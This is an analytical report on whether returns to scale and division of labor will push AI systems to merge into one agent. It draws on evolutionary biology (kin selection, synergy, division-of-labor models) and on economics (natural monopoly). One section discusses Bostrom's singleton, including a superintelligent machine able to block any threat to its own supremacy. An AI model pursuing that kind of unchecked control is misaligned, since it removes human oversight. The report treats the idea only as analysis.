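# Returns to scale and division of labor as pressures toward unified AI systems

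## What it means for many systems to become one, and where the gains come from

Returns to scale and division of labor are two economic explanations of why a group that produces together often does better than the same number of producers working apart. With returns to scale, a bigger operation may get more out of each hour of work or ton of material. With division of labor, members of a group specialize in different tasks and rely on one another's output. Biologists have used both ideas to explain how organisms that once lived separately became parts of a single larger organism, which has happened many times since life began. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the same reasoning implies that separate AI systems will end up as one because joining is advantageous. The quality of that forecast depends on what "one" means and where the gains come from.

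### Major transitions in evolution

Biologists call it a major transition when units that used to reproduce on their own come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. These units can be cells or insects, and this report also uses the word for AI systems and firms. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its modern form in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

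Animal bodies are the most familiar case of many systems becoming one. Animals descend from single-celled organisms whose daughter cells stayed attached after dividing. A skin cell cannot found a new animal, and its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. In insect colonies, whole animals depend on each other in a similar way. The queen of a higher termite species can no longer feed or rear her own young, and the workers can no longer reproduce. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell, and they can no longer multiply outside one.

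West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reduce the definition to two conditions. The members must depend on each other so heavily that they can replicate only within the group, and conflict inside the group must be so slight that a biologist can treat the group as one organism maximizing its own reproduction. Many cooperative groups fail at least one of these conditions. Slime mold cells clump together to disperse in hard times, but they can live singly for many generations, and cheats prosper among them. Social aphids have little conflict, but a queen can breed without her soldiers. Melipona bees depend on each other, but 5–14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens.

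Humans fail both conditions on this account. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, nevertheless keeps "societies with natural language" on his list of transitions, because he also counts new ways of storing and passing on information, such as language. The disagreement matters for AI. Human economies have far more occupations than any ant colony has castes, yet on the stricter test this specialization has not fused people into a single individual.

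Even a completed transition leaves some conflict behind. *The first major transition* (2026), a paper on the origin of life, describes selection among the lower-level units as partially suppressed but never eliminated. Cancer, for example, results when a body loses control over the multiplication of its cells. A group can also act as one in some matters but not in others. West and colleagues cite the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies forage and clear refuse like a single organism, while queen and workers are in conflict over the ratio of males to females.

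### Like units and unlike units

In his lecture slides *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, the biologist David Queller sorts the transitions into fraternal ones, in which units of the same kind join, as cells do in a body, and egalitarian ones, in which units of different kinds join, as the bacterium and its host did. The slides describe the differences roughly as follows.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
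|---|---|---|
| Examples | cells in a body, insects in a colony | nucleus and mitochondria in a cell, genes in a chromosome |
| Units | alike, interchangeable | unlike, not interchangeable |
| Some units give up reproducing | yes | no |
| Initial advantage | economies of scale | division of labor |
| What controls conflict | kinship | mutual dependence |

(Szathmáry has a different entry for what controls conflict in egalitarian transitions: fairness in reproduction.)

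In the row on initial advantage, size and specialization belong to different events. Cells that clump together gain at first from being many, for instance because a clump is harder for a predator to eat. Some of them specialize only later. West and colleagues conclude that the benefits of having different cell types may not explain why the clumps formed. Citing the human body as proof that specialization drives units together therefore probably gets the order of events wrong.

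"Join" is also a loose word for what happened in the fraternal cases. According to West and colleagues, permanent multicellularity has arisen only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after division. Where separate cells gather from the surroundings, as in slime molds, multicellularity has only ever been part-time, even when the cells were closely related. The obligate insect societies likewise began with offspring that stayed home to help their parents. So in two of the three standard examples the units were relatives that never dispersed, and only the mitochondrion began as an unrelated organism. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) discusses whether some transitions start entirely within one lineage, from parts that the lineage itself generates. A company running a thousand copies of its own AI model resembles the cells that stay together after division. Combining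 two rival companies' models would be more like a bacterium becoming the mitochondrion, and unions of that kind have been rarer.

A small calculation shows why family matters so much. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two interacting units are to share the same genes. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings or for parent and child, and 1/4 for half-siblings. Suppose a young insect can stay and help its mother raise 3 extra offspring, or leave and raise 2 of its own. Selection favors staying if the 3 siblings count for more than the 2 offspring after both are weighted by relatedness.

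- If the mother mates with one male for life, the extra young are full siblings. Staying is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and leaving 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the insect stays, and staying is also what produces the most young overall.
- If she mates with many males, the extra young are mostly half-siblings. Staying is worth only 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so the insect leaves, although the family as a whole would have had more young if it had stayed.

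A large enough benefit can still make it worthwhile for the half-sibling to help. With 5 extra young, staying is worth 1.25 and beats leaving. But the next decision may offer a smaller benefit, and whenever the ratio of benefit to cost drops below two to one, the helper's interest conflicts with the group's. This is why West and colleagues conclude that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot by itself make up for lower relatedness. To become one individual, a group needs both a gain from cooperation and members whose interests coincide across nearly every choice they face, whether through kinship or because the group can thoroughly suppress cheating.

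### From the biology to a forecast about AI

The argument that AI systems will fuse is that units gain from size and specialization when they combine, and that such gains have repeatedly produced larger individuals from smaller ones in the history of life. On this view, AI systems stand to gain at least as much from joining as cells did, and nothing in their makeup prevents it, so they will fuse too, perhaps eventually into a single agent.

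The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument from human history in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states, nation states and now international bodies. He thinks this trend points to a single agency at the top, an outcome he considers more likely than not. He expects a unified world to avoid arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonize space, problems that may be insoluble while many independent powers sit at the top level. But these gains come from being one agent, and they would exist even if a larger producer were no more efficient than a small one.

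The evolutionary version also needs something to act as natural selection among AI systems. Buyers who pick the cheapest or most capable system might do this, and so might actual Darwinian evolution. In April 2026, researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary and two partner institutions warned that "evolvable" AI systems, able to undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. They expect selection to favor cognitive capacity, which is different from favoring union. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) locates the growth of machine intelligence in "recursive agent ecologies beginning to fork and collaborate at scale", along with people working alongside AI, rather than in one mind.

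### Four things "one AI" could mean

The forecast's conclusion can be true in some senses while being false in others.

**One supplier** would mean that a single company provides all the AI anyone uses. It might sell a hundred quite different models.

**One set of weights** would mean that everybody's AI is the same trained model. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Any number of sessions, or instances, can run on the same weights at the same time, and if the developer publishes the weights, many competing suppliers can offer the same model. A company can also instruct its instance to bargain hard against another company's instance.

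The argument from evolution is about units coming to share **one goal**. Units merge when they come under one set of goals or one decision procedure, and so act as one agent. In exchange, units keep separate goals and trade goods or services because each benefits. Systems can share a goal without sharing weights, just as a cell's nucleus and mitochondria carry different genes but mostly succeed or fail together.

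A **singleton** is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no rival could thwart it, and so could a democratic world republic. Bostrom says a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. A singleton could also arise without conquest or treaty if every advanced culture converged on the same values, since he would count the result as an agency in his broad sense.

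A singleton can therefore have a busy market operating under it. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides worlds without a singleton into an oligopoly, where a few AIs hold a semi-stable balance, and a "fully diluted" world with almost infinitely many AIs. According to the post, any real continuation of capitalism assumes many independent agents trading peacefully under governments, law and property rights. If so, peaceful trade among AIs may depend on some unity above the traders, though the existing order of many states already provides much of it.

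### Four kinds of gain

Economists have separate names for the advantages that the argument runs together.

Returns to scale describe what happens to output when all inputs grow in the same proportion. They are increasing if twice the workers, machines and materials give more than twice the output, constant if they give exactly twice, and decreasing if they give less. With input prices fixed, increasing returns make the average cost per unit fall as production grows.

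Economies of scope exist when one producer can make several products for less than separate producers would spend in total. In symbols, C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b), where C(a, b) is the cost of producing quantities a and b of two products together. One farm can get wool and mutton from the same flock, whereas a wool farm and a mutton farm need two flocks. The gain comes from sharing something, here the sheep, and would exist even if a larger flock were no cheaper per head.

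Gains from specialization come from dividing up the work. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) hold that units combine because of synergies, which are joint effects that the parts could not achieve alone. Their economic example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten workers who divided the steps among them made upwards of 48,000 pins a day. Each working alone could probably not have made 20, so the gain was at least 240 times per worker. This gain need not involve returns to scale beyond the size of the crew, since a second crew of ten might add just another 48,000 pins. Dividing the work also does not make the ten workers one agent, even if they need each other to earn a living.

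Gains from trade can arise even when production does not change. If one person has bread and wants apples, and a neighbor has apples and wants bread, a swap leaves both better off although the total amount of bread and apples is the same. Differences in what each party can produce enlarge the gain, but it depends on there being two parties who have or want different things. If they merge into one agent, moving apples from one place to another may still be useful, but it is no longer trade.

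### Natural monopoly and its limits

Gains from size can be strong enough that a market has room for only one efficient producer. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, and the test for it is a property of costs named subadditivity: one producer can make the total more cheaply than any split of it among two or more. Write C(q) for what it costs a single producer to make q units. Costs are subadditive at a total output Q if

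C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q into two or more positive amounts.

A producer that pays a fixed cost of 100 before making anything, and then 1 per unit, has a total cost of C(q) = 100 + q. One producer makes 100 units for 200. Two producers making 50 units each spend 300 in total, 150 per producer. An uneven split does no better, because 90 and 10 units cost 190 and 110, which is also 300. Each additional producer adds 100 to the total cost and makes nothing that the first could not have made.

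Average cost keeps falling as output grows in this example, but subadditivity does not require that. Suppose crowding makes each further unit more expensive, with C(q) = 100 + q²/100. Average cost is then lowest at 100 units and rises beyond that. At 120 units, a single producer spends 244, which is still less than the 272 that two producers of 60 units each would spend in total. At 200 units, a single producer spends 500, while two producers of 100 units each spend only 400 in total. So whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on demand as well as technology, and growing demand can make room for several firms in a market that was once a natural monopoly.

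The cheapest arrangement does not always come about. Buyers may pay extra for variety or for the security of a second supplier, and a government may break up a monopoly or regulate its prices.

Suppose one producer takes the whole market of 100 units, and 100 customers buy one unit each. If the price just covers cost, each pays 2, where two producers would have had to charge 3. The customers still have separate budgets and goals, and they now have a conflict of interest with the producer, because a monopolist can charge more than 2. AI models have roughly this cost structure, since training costs a lot and each use costs much less, which is a reason to expect few suppliers. A dominant supplier might also build the same loyalty into every copy it sells, but that would be a separate decision about goals, which the cost structure does not force. Unless it does so, two companies suing each other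 can each use the same model for their side of the case.

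## Synergy as the reason cooperating units fuse

In his 1983 book *The Synergism Hypothesis*, Peter Corning of the Institute for the Study of Complex Systems generalized the idea that units fuse because joining benefits them. He argued that complex organisms and societies exist because natural selection preserves parts whose synergies help them survive and reproduce. Many rival accounts traced complexity to a tendency built into matter or life itself, such as the "order for free" that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote about in the 1990s. In Corning's account, complexity grows where the benefits of working together outweigh the drawbacks.

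Corning and Szathmáry hold that the benefits of cooperation are the cause of organized groups. They grant that this can look like backward logic, but the benefits in one generation cause the cooperation in the next. A lone hyena cannot separate a wildebeest calf from its mother, but when two hunt together, one can occupy the mother while the other takes the calf. If hyenas that hunt this way raise more young, and the young inherit the habit, joint hunting becomes more common. Corning and Szathmáry leave open how the first pair came to hunt together. It could have been a chance variation or a new behavior.

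Maynard Smith and Szathmáry reached a similar view independently in their 1995 book on the major transitions. They wrote that if an animal can raise 2 offspring alone, and a group of n can raise 3n, cooperation is advantageous. In their next book, in 1999, they wrote, "Cooperation will not evolve unless it pays." This condition is weaker than Corning's claim, because a benefit could be necessary for every transition and still not explain why one group fused and another did not.

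### Kinds of synergy and what they save

Corning and Szathmáry's list of synergies includes advantages of scale, threshold effects (where joint effort achieves little until enough members take part), complementary abilities, one partner speeding up another's work as a catalyst does, joint control of the surroundings, shared risks and costs, shared information, collective intelligence, an animal's partnership with its tools, and division of labor. In *Synergistic Selection and the Self-Made Man*, Corning counts a dozen or more types.

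Field biologists have measured the gain in some cases, several of which Corning (1996), in *The Co-Operative Gene*, brings together:

- **Joint control of the surroundings.** Emperor penguins that huddle through the Antarctic winter cut their energy use by 20–50%.
- **Scale.** Among southern sea lions in one breeding season, 1 of 143 pups born in large groups died, against 60% of the 57 pups born to solitary pairs. Subordinate males harassed and killed fewer pups in the groups, and fewer pups lost their mothers and starved.
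- **Complementary abilities.** Boran honey hunters in northern Kenya took 3.2 hours on average to find a bees' nest when a honeyguide bird led them, and 8.9 hours without one. The birds, which eat the wax, could not have got into 96% of the nests if people had not opened them with tools.

The sea lion figures come from observation rather than experiment, so the females that bred alone may have differed in other ways. But even if all three gains are as large as they look, they have not led any of these partners to fuse. Emperor penguins have no reason to huddle in summer, and the Boran and the honeyguides breed without each other's help. Animals can evidently save up to half their energy by cooperating and still remain separate.

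### Synergistic selection

Maynard Smith coined the term "synergistic selection" in 1982, originally for cooperation among non-relatives. In his later textbooks, he modeled it as a game between two players, each with a baseline of W₀ offspring. A cooperator gives up c offspring so that its partner gains b, and if both cooperate, each also gains a bonus s that neither could have produced alone.

| Payoff to | if the partner refuses | if the partner cooperates |
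|---|---|---|
| a refuser | W₀ | W₀ + b |
| a cooperator | W₀ − c | W₀ + b − c + s |

(Corning and Szathmáry's paper prints the last term as − s, but the numbers in its own example need a plus.)

If W₀ = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, then without a bonus a refuser gets 4 when its partner cooperates and 2 when its partner refuses, while a cooperator gets 3 and 1. Refusing is better whatever the partner does, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a bonus of s = 2, two cooperators get 5 each, and a refuser who exploits a cooperator still gets only 4. This makes cooperation an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everybody follows it, a rare deviant does worse. The same is true whenever s is larger than c. But refusing is also stable, because a lone cooperator among refusers gets 1 while they get 2.

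A simpler example shows how much this second stable state matters. Let W₀ = 2, b = 0, c = 2 and s = 3. A loner always gets 2, a cooperator paired with a loner gets 0, and two cooperators get 3 each. Let m be the chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator. The cooperator's average payoff is 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m, which exceeds the loner's 2 only if m is greater than 2/3.

If partners meet at random, m equals the share of cooperators in the population. Where half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and decline. Where 90% cooperate, they average 2.7 and spread until no loners are left. A single mutant cooperator among loners gets 0 and dies out, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Synergy alone can therefore sustain cooperation that is already common but can't start it.

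A larger joint gain reduces how often cooperators need to meet one another, but not to zero. If two cooperators got 20 each, cooperators would still need to meet one another more than a tenth of the time. This requirement would disappear if a cooperator paired with a loner still got 2, because a failed attempt would then lose nothing and any joint gain would be enough.

Kinship helps cooperation get started because a gene that is rare in the population is not rare among its carrier's relatives. In the simplest models, m = r + (1 − r)p, where r is relatedness and p is the share of cooperators in the population. Clones have r = 1, so m = 1 and cooperation spreads from the first mutant. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so cooperation spreads only once p passes 1/3, half the share that strangers need.

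David Queller built this into Hamilton's rule, the rule behind the earlier example of the young insect that stays or leaves. In its short form, the rule is that helping spreads if rb > c. *The Co-Operative Gene* recounts how Queller in 1985 added a coefficient for effects that cooperators produce jointly. For the game above, the extended rule comes out as

rb + ms > c.

The ordinary benefit b is multiplied by relatedness r, because help that reaches loners and cooperators alike gives cooperators no edge. The bonus s is multiplied by m, the chance of meeting another cooperator, because only pairs of cooperators receive it. With b = 0, s = 3 and c = 2, the rule gives 3m > 2, so m must exceed two thirds, as before. Because m depends on how common cooperators already are, r, b and c alone no longer determine whether cooperation is favored. Corning and Szathmáry, drawing on a review by Jonathan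 Birch and Samir Okasha, note that the payoff version of Hamilton's rule works well without synergy but needs case-by-case changes when synergy is present.

Unlike a mutant, a company that starts a thousand copies of a model can have all of them cooperate from the first minute, so m is 1 and any joint gain above the loner's payoff is enough. Systems from rival companies probably face something closer to the mutant's problem. The first one to open its memory or tools to the others is worse off until enough of them do the same.

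### Why synergy does not hold a group together

Corning and Szathmáry do not claim that synergy is sufficient, and they describe when it fails. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had compared two ways of rowing a boat across a river. If two oarsmen sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, one can slack off and let the other do the work. If each has only one oar, on opposite sides, slacking sends the boat in circles. The second arrangement enforces cooperation by itself, and Corning and Szathmáry expect it to be common wherever partners do different, indispensable jobs. For example, the rest of a cell's machinery cannot do the work of missing mitochondria.

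But indispensable jobs are not always enough to hold cooperating units together. In a scheme that the chemist Manfred Eigen proposed for the origin of life, molecule A helps to copy molecule B, and B helps to copy A. Neither can grow without the other, so the synergy is complete. Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979 that a mutant of A could be copied faster with B's help while giving little or no help in return. The mutant spreads and the whole system goes extinct. One remedy is to enclose the molecules in separate compartments, since compartments with fewer of these mutants grow faster.

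Cooperation can persist in randomly formed local groups if a molecule benefits from its own contribution. Otherwise, the molecule's neighbors have to be copies of it, or the groups have to compete and reproduce as groups.

West and colleagues, and biologists who work on kin selection generally, treat conditions like these as central to the explanation. In their view, efficiency explains only why cooperation is beneficial, not why it lasts or leads to fusion.

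*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) summarizes an inequality by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma that combines relatedness and efficiency. It applies to the young insect's choice, described earlier, between raising b extra siblings and c offspring of its own. If the parents mate for life, the insect is equally related to siblings and offspring, so relatedness cancels, leaving b/c > 1. In Boomsma's account, a transition of this kind requires equal relatedness, and a benefit that exceeds the cost over many generations then completes it. Synergy is therefore also part of the kin-selection account, as the ratio b/c.

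Evidence from insects favors giving relatedness more weight in explaining fusion. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with a single male and never mated again. This holds for ants, termites, vespine wasps and the bee group that includes honeybees. Gains from group living are widespread, even among animals that never fused, such as penguins and sea lions. Relatedness is the better candidate for explaining fusion because it separates the fused cases from the unfused ones.

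Bourke thinks even Boomsma's condition may be incomplete, because kinship among siblings still leaves room for conflict. A daughter in an insect family might do better by taking over from the founding queen, whereas cells in a clone have nothing to gain from replacing one another.

### Corning's reply

Corning has replied that kin-selection theorists look at only part of their own equation. He and Szathmáry quote the biologist Raghavendra Gadagkar, who complained in 2010 that most empirical studies inspired by the theory "neglected the benefit and cost terms" and concentrated on relatedness. *The Co-Operative Gene* lists cases where relatedness seems secondary. Vampire bats, which die if they fail to feed for two nights in a row, share blood with unrelated roostmates as well as with kin, and the recipients usually return the favor later. Scheel and Packer found that African lionesses hunted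 in groups when the prey was large enough to need a group, regardless of how closely related they were.

Corning also argues that synergy can lead a group to suppress conflict among its members. If the group's output is valuable enough, punishing those who threaten it is worth the effort for some members, and their incentive to do so grows as they come to depend more on the group. This is a fair reason not to treat conflict and payoff as unrelated causes.

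In his latest restatement, *The Synergism Hypothesis*, Corning (2025) goes further and writes that cooperation among unrelated individuals "utterly contradicts inclusive fitness theory", the general theory from which Hamilton's rule comes. This is too strong. When r = 0, Queller's version of the rule reduces to ms > c, which allows unrelated partners to cooperate whenever each gains enough from the other's company. The theory does rule out the narrower case of an animal permanently giving up its own reproduction to raise the young of strangers, but vampire bats and lionesses don't do that. Corning's own paper with Szathmáry also treated kin selection and synergistic selection as compatible.

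Most of the 2025 article covers other topics, such as gene swapping among bacteria, learning in animals and the oxygen that early microbes put into the atmosphere. These topics bear on how gene-centered evolution is, but not much on what makes units fuse. The article does not address West and colleagues' argument.

Corning has a better case in fusions between unrelated organisms, which kinship can't explain. The mitochondrion is the famous example, and in 1996 Corning described a similar one from Kwang Jeon's laboratory work. A strain of *Amoeba proteus* became infected with bacteria that resisted its digestive enzymes. After 200 generations, or about 18 months, the relationship had become mutually beneficial, and after 10 years neither partner could live without the other. Unrelated organisms can therefore unite, and can do so quickly. But the partnership began as an infection and the benefit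 to both came later, so it is hard to say that they joined because each gained.

### Gains that come after the union

The amoeba's history suggests that synergy may be a result of union as often as its cause. Some models of insect societies follow the same order. A mother first manipulates her offspring into helping, against their interests. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* shows how she may then evolve to specialize in laying eggs, which makes each helper's work more valuable, until the benefit is large enough for helping to be in the offspring's own interest. A biologist who measured such a colony today would find a large benefit from cooperation, but would be wrong to conclude that the benefit started it.

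Deacon (2022), in *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution*, makes the same criticism of Corning, that showing a joint arrangement is efficient does not explain how it arose. Deacon adds that if synergy were always an advantage, transitions should be the rule, yet only a handful of major ones have occurred in more than three billion years of evolution. In his alternative, when two organisms each supply something the other needs, each one's own ability to make what it receives becomes redundant, and natural selection stops weeding out mutations that damage that ability. The abilities decay until neither organism can live alone. On this account the units fuse because each has lost an ability, and the loss need not have made either of them more productive.

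Corning can answer the argument from rarity because he has always said that the gains depend on circumstances. For example, certain root fungi help plants grow in soil low in phosphorus but can become parasites where phosphorus is plentiful. If costs often outweigh benefits, transitions should be rare. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because unfavorable circumstances can explain any group's failure to form.

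### Can the hypothesis fail?

The definitions make this problem worse. Corning and Szathmáry count a joint effect as synergy even if no one can quantify it. Their definition of cooperation, like Corning's own, includes relationships that one side is forced into, such as slavery. Every surviving group has some such effect, so the general form of the hypothesis can explain all of them. Its critics have a milder version of the same problem, because the most general form of Hamilton's rule is always true and has no predictive power, according to Birch and Okasha's review.

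*The Co-Operative Gene* proposes three ways to test for synergy: game theory, removing a part to see what happens, and comparing groups with individuals. Game theory works out what follows from a given set of payoffs, but someone still has to measure the payoffs. Removing a cell's mitochondria shows that the cell needs them now, but it can't identify the original cause, because the cell would also need them if it had simply lost the ability to do without them, as Deacon proposes.

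Comparing species is more useful, provided the prediction comes before the result. Craig Packer and Lore Ruttan reanalyzed 28 studies covering 60 species and concluded that animals tend to hunt together only when each gets more food that way than it would alone. If the species that hunt in groups had turned out to eat less per head, that would have counted against the synergy account of group hunting. Claims like this, about a specific behavior and a measurable payoff, can be tested, and some have passed.

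Those tests address why animals cooperate, though. Kin-selection theory makes a prediction about fusion itself that could prove false: a lineage with permanently sterile workers whose founding females had mated with many males would count heavily against it. The synergy account makes no equivalent prediction. The closest it comes is Corning and Szathmáry's conditions for a lasting joint enterprise. The enterprise must produce a net benefit overall, each participant must come out ahead, and something must keep the members in, such as mutual dependence, the lack of a better alternative or a penalty for leaving. Two companies with a long-term supply contract can meet all of these conditions without merging.

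## When dividing tasks beats doing everything

Corning and Szathmáry list division of labor as a synergy, but it is not always beneficial. A member that puts all its effort into one task produces nothing else, so the others have to make up the difference. Under the standard condition in evolutionary theory, specialists beat generalists when returns accelerate, meaning that doubling an individual's effort on a task more than doubles the result. If it less than doubles the result, returns diminish and generalists do better. Unlike returns to scale, this comparison keeps the group the same size and changes only how its members divide their effort.

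### Two cells with one unit of effort each

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod applied the condition to the split between germ cells, which reproduce, and somatic cells, which keep the body alive. In a minimal version, two cells each divide one unit of effort between reproduction and survival. Effort e on either task yields e to the power a, so returns accelerate if a is above 1 and diminish if it is below 1. The group's fitness is its total reproduction times its total survival, since a group with zero of either leaves no descendants.

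Suppose a = 2. Generalist cells put half a unit into each task and get 0.5² = 0.25 from each. The pair's totals are both 0.5, so its fitness is their product, 0.25. If one cell only reproduces and the other only works on survival, both totals are 1 and fitness is 1. If a = 0.5 instead, each generalist gets about 0.71 from each task, both totals are about 1.41, and fitness is 2. The specialists' fitness is still 1.

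| Returns to effort | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| diminishing (a = 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| constant (a = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| accelerating (a = 2) | 0.25 | 1 |

For any a, generalists score 4 to the power (1 − a) and specialists score 1, so their scores are equal at a = 1. Partial specialization also helps when a = 2. Two cells that divide their effort three to one, in opposite directions, score 0.39, compared with 0.25 for generalists. Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, found in a more general model that selection favors specialization to the point where some individuals depend completely on the help of others.

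The two tasks are equally demanding in this example, but they need not be. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (2025) estimates that a solitary digger wasp spends about a third of her resources on eggs and two-thirds on feeding the young. Suppose two females, who would each have raised one offspring alone, split the work. With constant returns, the egg-layer can lay three times as many eggs, but the other female can provide only 50% more food. The pair then has three eggs but enough food for only 1.5 offspring, fewer than the two they would have raised separately. With two food-gatherers per egg-layer, the group would only break even. For a pair of specialists to do better than two solitary females, a would have to exceed about 1.7.

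### Why returns might accelerate

One reason to divide tasks is that some interfere with each other. Single-celled relatives of the green alga *Volvox* swim with flagella, but the organelles that anchor the flagella also take part in cell division, so a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* describes how colonial species solved this problem with sterile cells that specialize in swimming. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, give a similar example from cyanobacteria, in which oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzymes that fix nitrogen. They also point to tasks that require a large initial investment. In the colonial algae, a cell has to grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce, so a small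 investment in reproduction yields nothing.

Adam Smith thought dividing tasks helps because practice makes specialized workers more dexterous. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021) treat the biological condition as an extension of his idea in *Losing out to improve group fitness*. But specialists aren't always more productive. In 2008, Anna Dornhaus compared workers of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* at four tasks and found that specialists got no more done in a given time than less specialized workers.

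Accelerating returns can also appear after cells have started living in groups. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021) describes an experiment that exposed ten lines of a single-celled alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, to a predatory rotifer. Within about 500 generations, the algae had evolved to grow in groups, and the trade-off between survival and reproduction in those groups had the shape that favors specialists. This is evidence that the condition can arise quickly, but it doesn't show that sterile cells follow. Accelerating returns found in a group today may therefore not have existed before the group formed.

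Accelerating returns are one of three factors that can favor specialization in the general model of Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012), *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*. Another is that members may differ from the start, for instance because some are better positioned for a task. The third is synergy in a narrow sense, where one member's specialization makes another's more valuable.

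### The cost of switching tasks

Suppose two workers have ten hours each and produce one unit an hour at either of two tasks, but lose two hours when they change from one to the other. If each worker splits their time evenly between the tasks, they each make 4 units of both, or 8 of each in total. If each specializes in one task, they make 10 of each. The whole gain comes from not switching, since neither worker improves with practice.

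Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues tested this in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor* (2012) with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Goldsby describes the setup in detail in *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (2011). Each group consisted of clones, and each of nine kinds of logic task gave access to a separate, limited resource. A group reproduced once it had collected 500 units. Groups did best if their members covered many tasks, whether as generalists or as specialists. An organism that changed tasks lost 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles, depending on the treatment, and Goldsby ran each treatment 50 times.

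She measured division of labor by how well an organism's identity predicts the task it does, which is zero if every organism does the same mix. The measure averaged 0.49 with no switching cost, 0.79 at 25 cycles and 1.09 at 50. Groups in all three treatments performed about five or six kinds of task, so they differed in how they divided the tasks among organisms. When groups had to collect 1,000 units instead of 500, the averages were closer together, at 0.76, 0.87 and 0.91, and only the highest and lowest switching costs differed significantly. Groups had by then used up the initial stock of resources and had to work on all the tasks at once to gather new ones as they came in, which gave them a reason to divide the work even without a switching cost.

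Evidence for switching costs in animals is thinner. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* (2017) reports that workers lose time between tasks, and notes that earlier evidence for such delays was scarce. A separate simulation in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* (2012) also produced specialists when switching took time, but it sometimes produced them even when specialization had no direct benefit. So finding specialists in a group does not prove that they make it more productive.

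### Who shares with whom

Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) found in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* that specialization can give a group higher fitness even with diminishing returns, if cells share only with the cells attached to them. In their model, cells can share survival benefits but not reproduction, because two cells cannot each do half of a cell division. The group's fitness is the sum of each cell's reproduction times the survival benefit it has after sharing.

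Four cells form a ring, and each splits its survival output equally among itself and its two neighbors. With a = 1, four generalists have a total fitness of 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. If helpers, which work only on survival, alternate with reproducers, each helper gives a third of its output to each neighbor, and the third it keeps is wasted. Each reproducer then receives 2/3, so the total fitness is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. With a = 0.9, specialists still reach 1.33, while generalists reach 1.15.

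The specialists win at a = 0.9 although they produce less. The two helpers together make 2 units of survival benefit, where four generalists would make 2.14, and the same is true of reproduction. The specialists win because a cell's fitness is its survival benefit multiplied by its reproduction. One cell with a full unit of each has a fitness of 1, while two cells with half a unit of each have a fitness of only 1/4 each. Concentrating both in the same cells therefore raises total fitness, provided not too much of the helpers' output goes to other helpers. If all four cells were connected to one another, half of that output would go to helpers, each reproducer would receive only 1/2, and at a = 1 the specialists would have no advantage.

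Yanni and colleagues also simulated 1,000 competing groups of ten cells for 1,000 generations. With full sharing, some specialization is advantageous in a ring once a exceeds 0.75. If helpers connect only to reproducers and reproducers only to helpers, in a pattern with more links than the ring, the threshold falls to 0.6. In a fully connected group it is 1. In random networks, generalists persisted at every a below 1 only when almost none or almost all of the possible connections were present. Chains and branching trees also favored specialists. These shapes arise when cells stay attached after dividing, as they did in most of the lineages that became complex multicellular organisms.

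Cooper and colleagues accept the result but doubt how far it explains the first specialized cells. They found that specialists can win under constant returns even in a fully mixed group, with no unusual shape, if cells give away enough of what they make (more than 90% in a group of ten). But without accelerating returns, the cells always need something to tell them which role to take. When cells in the models chose roles at random, specialization evolved only if returns accelerated.

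In the two-cell case, if each cell flips a coin to choose its role, then half the time both pick the same role and the group scores zero. The average score is 0.5, which beats generalists only when a is above 1.5. Goldsby's digital organisms could avoid this problem because she had given them instructions for sensing their position and sending messages. Deleting the messaging instructions from the groups that did logic tasks cut their median division of labor to zero. In a variant with 25 possible roles, one group of 25 clones filled 24 of them by having each organism compute its role as its column number plus five times its row number. A company that runs many copies of one AI model can avoid the coin flip more easily by telling each copy what to do, though that doesn't establish that a team of AI agents gains from specializing.

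### What the models take for granted

These gains depend on sharing. If the two specialist cells with a = 2 kept their products to themselves, one could not survive and the other could not reproduce, so neither would leave offspring. Generalists would do better, even though returns accelerate.

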